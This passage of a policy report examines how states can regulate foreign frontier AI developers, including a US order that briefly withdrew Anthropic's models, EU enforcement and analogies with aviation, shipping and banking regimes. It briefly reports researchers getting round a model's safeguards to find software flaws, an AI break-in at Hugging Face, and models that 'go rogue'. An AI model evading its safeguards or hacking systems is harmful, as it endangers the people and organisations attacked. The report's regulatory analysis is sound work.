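Barbados could use the developer's other products as leverage. For example, it could allow sales of a public model only if the developer supplied a summary of the risks from its unreleased ones, like the summaries large developers must send to California. Barbados could not independently check the summary, and the developer might leave the market to avoid writing it.

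Employees are another possible source of information. The EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a foreign regulator can do little to protect a Californian employee who loses their job for using it.

### A model that causes harm without being offered locally

When asked at the Bridgetown summit, Mottley said a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, allAfrica reported. Even if the developer had never offered the model there, the effects principle would allow Barbados to apply its hacking and liability laws, and its police could examine the bank's computers. The police would need American help to question the developer's staff or obtain records the developer refused to hand over.

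The bank could sue in Barbados, but if the developer had no assets there, the bank would need an American court to enforce the award. American courts are more willing to enforce foreign awards of damages than foreign fines. They can still refuse if the developer had too little connection with Barbados, and harm there may not be enough. The bank might do better to sue in California from the start.

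A country may not know which developer to pursue. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. Paragraph (4) of the sample rule should therefore state that it covers harm in the country even if the developer never released the model there. A developer with no business in the country could ignore that duty with little consequence, but one that sold other products there would risk losing business.

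### Macron's and Mottley's conditions for market access

Macron's proposal to make market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles would need considerable redrafting to become law. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" gives a regulator very little to check. The text published by the Élysée also records agreement on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which a duty to accept broad principles would not provide.

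Requiring a signature could also exclude companies that test their models as thoroughly as the signatories do. Google and Meta, which were not on the first lists of signatories, might be examples. A law that required evaluations and incident reports would avoid this problem. France could not impose such a condition alone, because the AI Act sets the rules for the whole EU market, and trade law would require the same treatment for French developers such as Mistral AI.

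Mottley makes a more specific demand, that every sale include the buyer's right to say "that's it. No more". A statute could require developers to cut off all Barbadian accounts within an hour of an official order. This would be precise but would depend on the developer's cooperation. Barbados could also order local internet providers to block the developer's servers, but many models run on large cloud services, where they share internet addresses with unrelated businesses. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of Amazon and Google addresses and disrupted other services, while Telegram kept working.

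Neither method would stop an agent abroad from attacking Barbados. A national kill switch would mainly help if the danger came from a model that Barbadians were using, and hospitals that relied on that model would need a backup. Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

### What only the home state can do

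The United States has far more power over an American developer than other countries do, because it can base its jurisdiction on both territory and nationality. Its officials can search offices, seize computers, question staff and stop training runs, if American law allows it. Another country that hosts the company's data centres could inspect or shut down the machines there, but not the rest of the business.

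In June 2026 a US government order under this power led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the government ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

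The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but foreign partners were still waiting at the end of the month.

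Users abroad lost both models for nearly three weeks without warning, though they could switch to older versions of Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies with the models built into their sales or coding tools might face interruptions. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Britain still lost access to the model. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised Washington for being ready to cut foreigners off "arbitrarily and abruptly" from the best American models.

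The order's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department issued it through the kind of letter that tells a company it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt is an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. It also notes that American regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could respond that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, but by then Anthropic had been complying for 11 days.

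In July a State Department cable told American diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely switch off US technology abroad, according to Stanciuc's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). The June order had much the same effect without a remote switch. Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that some members of Congress want to go further and let the government quickly order developers to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public.

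### How the EU has used its powers since August

Among authorities outside the United States and China that regulate frontier models, the EU has the strongest enforcement powers. These took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The EU can order a foreign developer to withdraw a model from the EU but not from the rest of the world. Collecting fines should be easier for the EU than it was for the authorities that pursued Clearview, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have subsidiaries in Ireland.

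The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. The Commission can fine a company that fails to answer or gives misleading information.

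The EU's reported enforcement so far consists mainly of questions, including the later ones to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. This slower procedure gives a developer time to answer the case against it, though it seems timid beside the American order. Anthropic complained that the US government had sent no specific details of its concern and had not followed a transparent process. The EU would need to act much faster to deal with an imminent danger.

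### Evaluators, access and foreign test results

Most countries have no unit for evaluating models. The EU has one, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that it had 36 staff when its new powers took effect.

The cost of computing power may be a smaller obstacle than hiring staff. The illustrative cyberattack test has 400 tasks with ten attempts each, or 4,000 attempts in total. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the lower limit in the measurement network's joint exercise, the test would use 10 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, this would cost $100,000, which Barbados could afford. Hiring people who can design the tasks and bring out a model's full abilities would be much harder.

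A well-staffed institute also needs access to the models it tests. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The US framework for frontier models has not been published, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

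A country with the sample rule could still refuse to allow a model's release there until an evaluator had tested it. But the United States would control when testing could begin, so the country's users might wait months for a model that Americans already had.

Recognising foreign evaluations would shorten that wait and save scarce staff. Barbados could add this paragraph:

> (10) The authority may accept a foreign evaluation if the evaluator tested the version intended for release here, used a method the authority recognises, and gives the authority the full records. The authority may order further tests of anything the evaluation left out.

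Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted one another's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules, which government inspectors check. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. AI evaluators do not yet have a comparable system of inspected laboratories, and their methods for testing agents still produce inconsistent results.

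Paragraph (10) would let Barbados rely on a British cyberattack test and then run its own check of the model's safeguards in Barbadian creole. Barbados should be more cautious about accepting a test from the developer's home government, which may want its own companies to succeed or may keep the records secret.

### Whether developers comply or leave

Rules in a large market can change what companies do worldwide. Companies often apply EU rules everywhere when separate versions of a product would cost more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide in 2018. Apple put USB-C ports on all its new iPhones in 2023, before an EU rule on common chargers took effect.

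Other companies have held products back. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but waited until December to offer it in the EU. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU until 2025. When Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News was worth more to Google's search business than to Meta.

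The sample rule could affect users everywhere or only those in the EU. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for each market. If an EU evaluation revealed a flaw that required retraining, users everywhere would probably get the improved model. Release dates are much easier to vary by country, so the developer could sell the model elsewhere while it waited for the EU's evaluators.

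A small country has less influence over whether a foreign developer complies or leaves its market. Suppose a developer earns $10 a year per inhabitant and a full evaluation costs $2 million. In the EU, with about 450 million people, the evaluation would cost about 0.04% of the developer's annual revenue there. In Barbados, with about 280,000 people, it would cost about 71%, and the developer might well leave. But if Barbados accepted an evaluation that the developer had already paid for in Europe, the extra cost would be little more than the paperwork.

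## How aviation, shipping, nuclear, banking and car safety rules became national law

Aviation already depends on countries recognising one another's safety checks. When an American airliner lands in Barbados, officials there accept its US airworthiness certificate instead of testing the aircraft again. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires this if the American rules are at least as strict as the treaty's minimum standards, according to the text published by the Philippine Judiciary. Many governments have also written international safety standards for ships, nuclear plants, banks and cars into national law, sometimes without a treaty requiring it.

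| Field | Who sets the standard | What obliges a state to enact it | How a state may depart from it | What happens if it does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency | The Chicago Convention | By notifying ICAO of the difference | Poor audit results; other states may restrict its airlines |
| Shipping | Governments meeting at the IMO, the UN's shipping agency | The SOLAS treaty on safety at sea | By objecting to an amendment in time | Foreign ports may detain its ships |
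| Nuclear power | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A treaty, but only for general duties | Freely, where the IAEA's detailed standards are concerned | Criticism from other governments |
| Banking | The Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors | Nothing in law | Freely | A low published grade |
| Cars | A forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) | The 1958 Agreement, for each regulation the state applies | By not applying a regulation | Other countries may stop sales of cars that fall short |

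### Aviation

ICAO has 193 member states, and a Council of 36 of them adopts its standards by a two-thirds vote. Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits every member to work towards uniform rules. Under Article 38, a state that cannot comply with a standard, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. This duty does not cover recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*.

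ICAO can therefore set a demanding standard before every country can meet it, but the system works only if governments know where their own rules differ from the standard. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* found that more than 60% of audited states had an effective way to identify and report differences, while 80% struggled to identify and publish the significant ones for airlines and pilots.

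ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions that the auditors mark as satisfactory. The table shows average scores for 159 states.

| What the auditors examined | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing inspection of companies | 58.6% | 63.1% |
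| Fixing the safety problems found | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Overall | 62.5% | 68.7% |

In West and Central Africa, the 2024 average was 83% for legislation but only 36% for fixing problems. A parliament could likewise pass the sample rule quickly and then have nobody to enforce it. Incident reporting is another weak point. Only 38% of states had the process they needed to investigate serious incidents effectively, and ICAO found that investigation was harder because companies did not report incidents immediately.

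The scores measure government oversight, not the chance of a crash. New Zealand's score fell to 70.05% in its 2025 audit, although ICAO found no significant safety issues (Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand, 2026). *Nigeria Records Improved Aviation Safety Performance* (Izuora, 2026) reports that Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026. The higher score does not show that flying is safer in Nigeria. It came from a mission to check corrections to earlier problems, while New Zealand's came from an audit.

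Accident figures are also hard to interpret. Fatal airline accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Fatal accidents have become rarer since the audits began, and ICAO credits the audits, better technology and other measures. Nobody can separate their effects, because the audits cover all member states and leave no comparison group.

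### Shipping

Governments adopted the first SOLAS treaty in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold, according to IMO's *Conventions*. For most technical rules, the 1974 version therefore treats a government as having accepted an amendment unless it objects.

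i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure. Two-thirds of the governments voting in the IMO's safety committee must first adopt the amendment. Governments then normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone who has not objected. If the IMO sent out an amendment on 1 January 2027 with a one-year objection period, it would take effect on 1 July 2028.

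A government that objects does not have to follow the amendment, but other countries may then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject. A government that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year without losing recognition. Each country still has to set penalties in its own law.

The IMO cannot enforce SOLAS, but a port can stop a dangerous foreign ship from leaving. European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections through an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025, 4.18% of inspections led to a detention, up from 4.03% in 2024, and members banned 19 ships from their ports, according to Paris MoU (2026).

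The Paris MoU also publishes White, Grey and Black Lists of the countries where ships are registered. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained the ship in 44 of 138 inspections of Cameroon-registered ships (32%), compared with 23 of 1,742 for Norway (1.3%). These lists influence which ships inspectors consider risky, so a country's bad record brings its ships more inspections.

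Inspectors concentrate on risky ships, so detention rates do not show how safe the world's fleet is. A rise could mean worse ships or stricter inspectors. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* treats the correlation between the detention rate and a falling casualty rate in the Asia-Pacific as proof that inspections work. Newer ships and better navigation could also explain part of the fall in casualties.

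### Nuclear power

The IAEA's safety standards are advisory for governments, except in work that the agency carries out or assists. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is binding but more general than the standards. It requires each party to have safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Each party must submit a report every three years for other governments to review, according to the British regulator (ONR, 2026).

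In April 2026, 87 of the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety took part in its review. Thirteen filed no report and 33 asked no written questions, according to the parties' *Summary Report* (2026). None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than their number suggests. The groups of reviewing countries used different methods and reached different kinds of conclusions, despite having a common checklist. The participation figures do not show whether any reactor became safer.

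The review has no penalty for poor performance, and attempts to strengthen the treaty have had limited success. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

### Banking

The Basel Committee's standards for banks, such as how much capital they need to absorb losses, have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Members agreed to apply the last parts of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, from January 2023. According to the Committee, by the end of September 2025 the new credit risk rules were in force in about 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, but the market risk rules in only about 40%. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reports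 that in March 2026 about 75% had implemented the outstanding reforms or were about to, and the rest planned to.

A voluntary standard can therefore reach most of its intended countries, though often years late. The adoption rates do not show whether banks became safer, or how many countries would have tightened their rules after the crisis even without Basel.

The committee also checks the content of national rules and publishes a grade. Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures recently received "largely compliant", one step below the top grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that authorities had addressed most of the 98 flaws found in assessments. But a poor grade does not oblige regulators to change their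 rules. In 2014 the committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they exempted some derivatives from a capital charge, and the EU has kept that exemption.

American banks object that the assessments reward similarity to Basel over safety. An article in the ABA Banking Journal argues that US rules require more capital than Basel does, yet get poor marks for technical differences. Assessing a country's AI rules could cause the same dispute if the country used a stricter capability threshold with an unusual test.

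### Cars

The 1958 Agreement has more than 50 parties, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Each party chooses which UN vehicle regulations to apply. If Japan approves a braking system under a regulation that Germany also applies, Germany must accept the approval without repeating the tests. If a country finds that an approved product does not meet the regulation, it can suspend sales until the manufacturer fixes the problem.

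Manufacturers benefit greatly because one approval opens many markets. The rules can also force a product out of a market. In 2024 Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan in the EU because the car did not meet a UN cybersecurity regulation, but continued to sell it elsewhere.

The United States and China are outside the 1958 Agreement. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the government tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. An approval from Japan therefore does not allow a car to be sold in the United States. But both countries belong to a looser agreement from 1998, under which members write global technical regulations by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own process for adopting it but does not have to adopt it.

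### What made governments act

Market access has been the strongest incentive. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grades other countries on whether they meet ICAO's standards. A Category 2 rating means that a country lacks the necessary laws or has a deficient aviation authority, as the FAA (2019) explained when it downgraded Costa Rica. Airlines from Category 2 countries may not start new services to the United States, according to International Airport Review's *FAA has determined Pakistan’s safety standards to be inefficient*.

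The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding American routes. Mexico reformed its aviation laws in 2023 and regained the higher rating that September. The timing and the lawmakers' stated aim make this better evidence that such a penalty can change national law than a worldwide average would be. Nuclear plants don't need to enter other countries as ships and aircraft do, and nuclear safety has no comparable penalty.

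Published grades work best when somebody acts on them. Port authorities inspect ships more often if their flag state is on the Black List, whereas the EU lost little by keeping its banking exemption. Even without a penalty, foreign governments can use grades to see which national rules they can rely on.

Poorer countries also need staff. ICAO found that 45% of states could not ensure that their authorities recruited and kept enough qualified people. Nigeria developed correction plans after its 2023 audit and received experts from a regional oversight body, according to Okeke-Korieocha. A Caribbean evaluation unit could similarly provide experts to Barbados. The IMO has also trained lawyers from poorer countries to write its treaties into national law, Marine Link reports.

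### How far the comparison holds for AI

Only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, so inspectors would have far fewer companies to check than in shipping, where port officers in the Asia-Pacific checked 19,980 ships in 2025. But this concentration gives a few governments great power over any agreement. No country has half the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, so no single government can use its share to block an amendment to SOLAS, the ship safety treaty. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to computing power, the United States could block every amendment alone.

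AI also changes much faster. SOLAS amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. That pace would suit reporting duties and general requirements for evaluators, but it would be too slow for updating the tasks in a hacking test.

A bigger difference is that AI evaluators can still get different scores from the same model, whereas an inspector can see whether a fire door closes, and two competent laboratories should measure nearly the same braking distance. A duty to accept foreign approvals, as with cars, would therefore be premature. An optional power to accept them, like the one in paragraph (10), is safer for now.

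AI also has no equivalent of aviation's long accident record. Even in aviation, with millions of flights a year, one crash can reverse the trend in deaths. A catastrophe caused by AI might never happen, or might happen once, so governments could not wait for outcome data before judging a testing rule. They would have to judge it by near misses, the accuracy of evaluators' predictions, and whether developers fixed the problems found.

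Rival countries can still cooperate on technical matters. China, Russia, Japan and Australia all belong to the Asia-Pacific ship inspection scheme, whose database is in Moscow, and the US Coast Guard is an observer, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. At the April nuclear review, Britain rejected Russia's attempt to report on the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, according to the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026). The parties still adopted a summary by consensus, after debates that the Swiss regulator ENSI (2026) called hard-fought.

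Rivals have a reason to accept each other's safety checks in shipping and aviation, because their ships and airliners need to enter each other's territory. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China cannot threaten to shut them out of its market. Governments also see frontier models as a source of military and economic advantage, so they are less willing to show a rival how a model works than to let that rival inspect a cargo ship.

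### Which model each AI proposal resembles

| AI proposal | Closest model | Main missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | ICAO, if states create the proposed institution | A duty to enact its standards or report differences |
| Singapore's framework convention | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Detailed rules that take effect unless states object |
| Guterres's framework | ICAO's audits | An agreed standard to audit against |
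| Paris Declaration | Basel accords | Published grades for each country's rules |
| Britain's G20 plan | Basel accords | A permanent committee of regulators to write the details |
| Macron's and Mottley's conditions for market access | Port inspections | A common certificate for officials to check |
| US–China incident channel | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Public criteria for what to report, and a place for other affected countries |

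Garekar reports that Balakrishnan named the IAEA as one model for a new AI institution. The comparison can mislead because the IAEA's best-known inspectors work under binding agreements, checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, while its safety reviewers visit plants by invitation. A government that wants an "IAEA for AI" has to choose between inspectors with a right of entry and expert advice, because the United States would find the inspectors much harder to accept.

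The Paris signatories have already promised common test methods and a public repository. Without a treaty, they could also add the feature they lack by letting experts from other countries grade their national rules each year. The grades would matter more if the signatories used them to decide whose evaluations to accept, because a good grade would then bring faster access to the market.

The early notification convention is the more encouraging precedent for the United States and China. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined, and neither had to let the other approve its reactors. If the United States and China later wanted to agree on AI test methods, the 1998 car agreement would be a better model than the 1958 one because it lets each government make the final decision on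 its own law.
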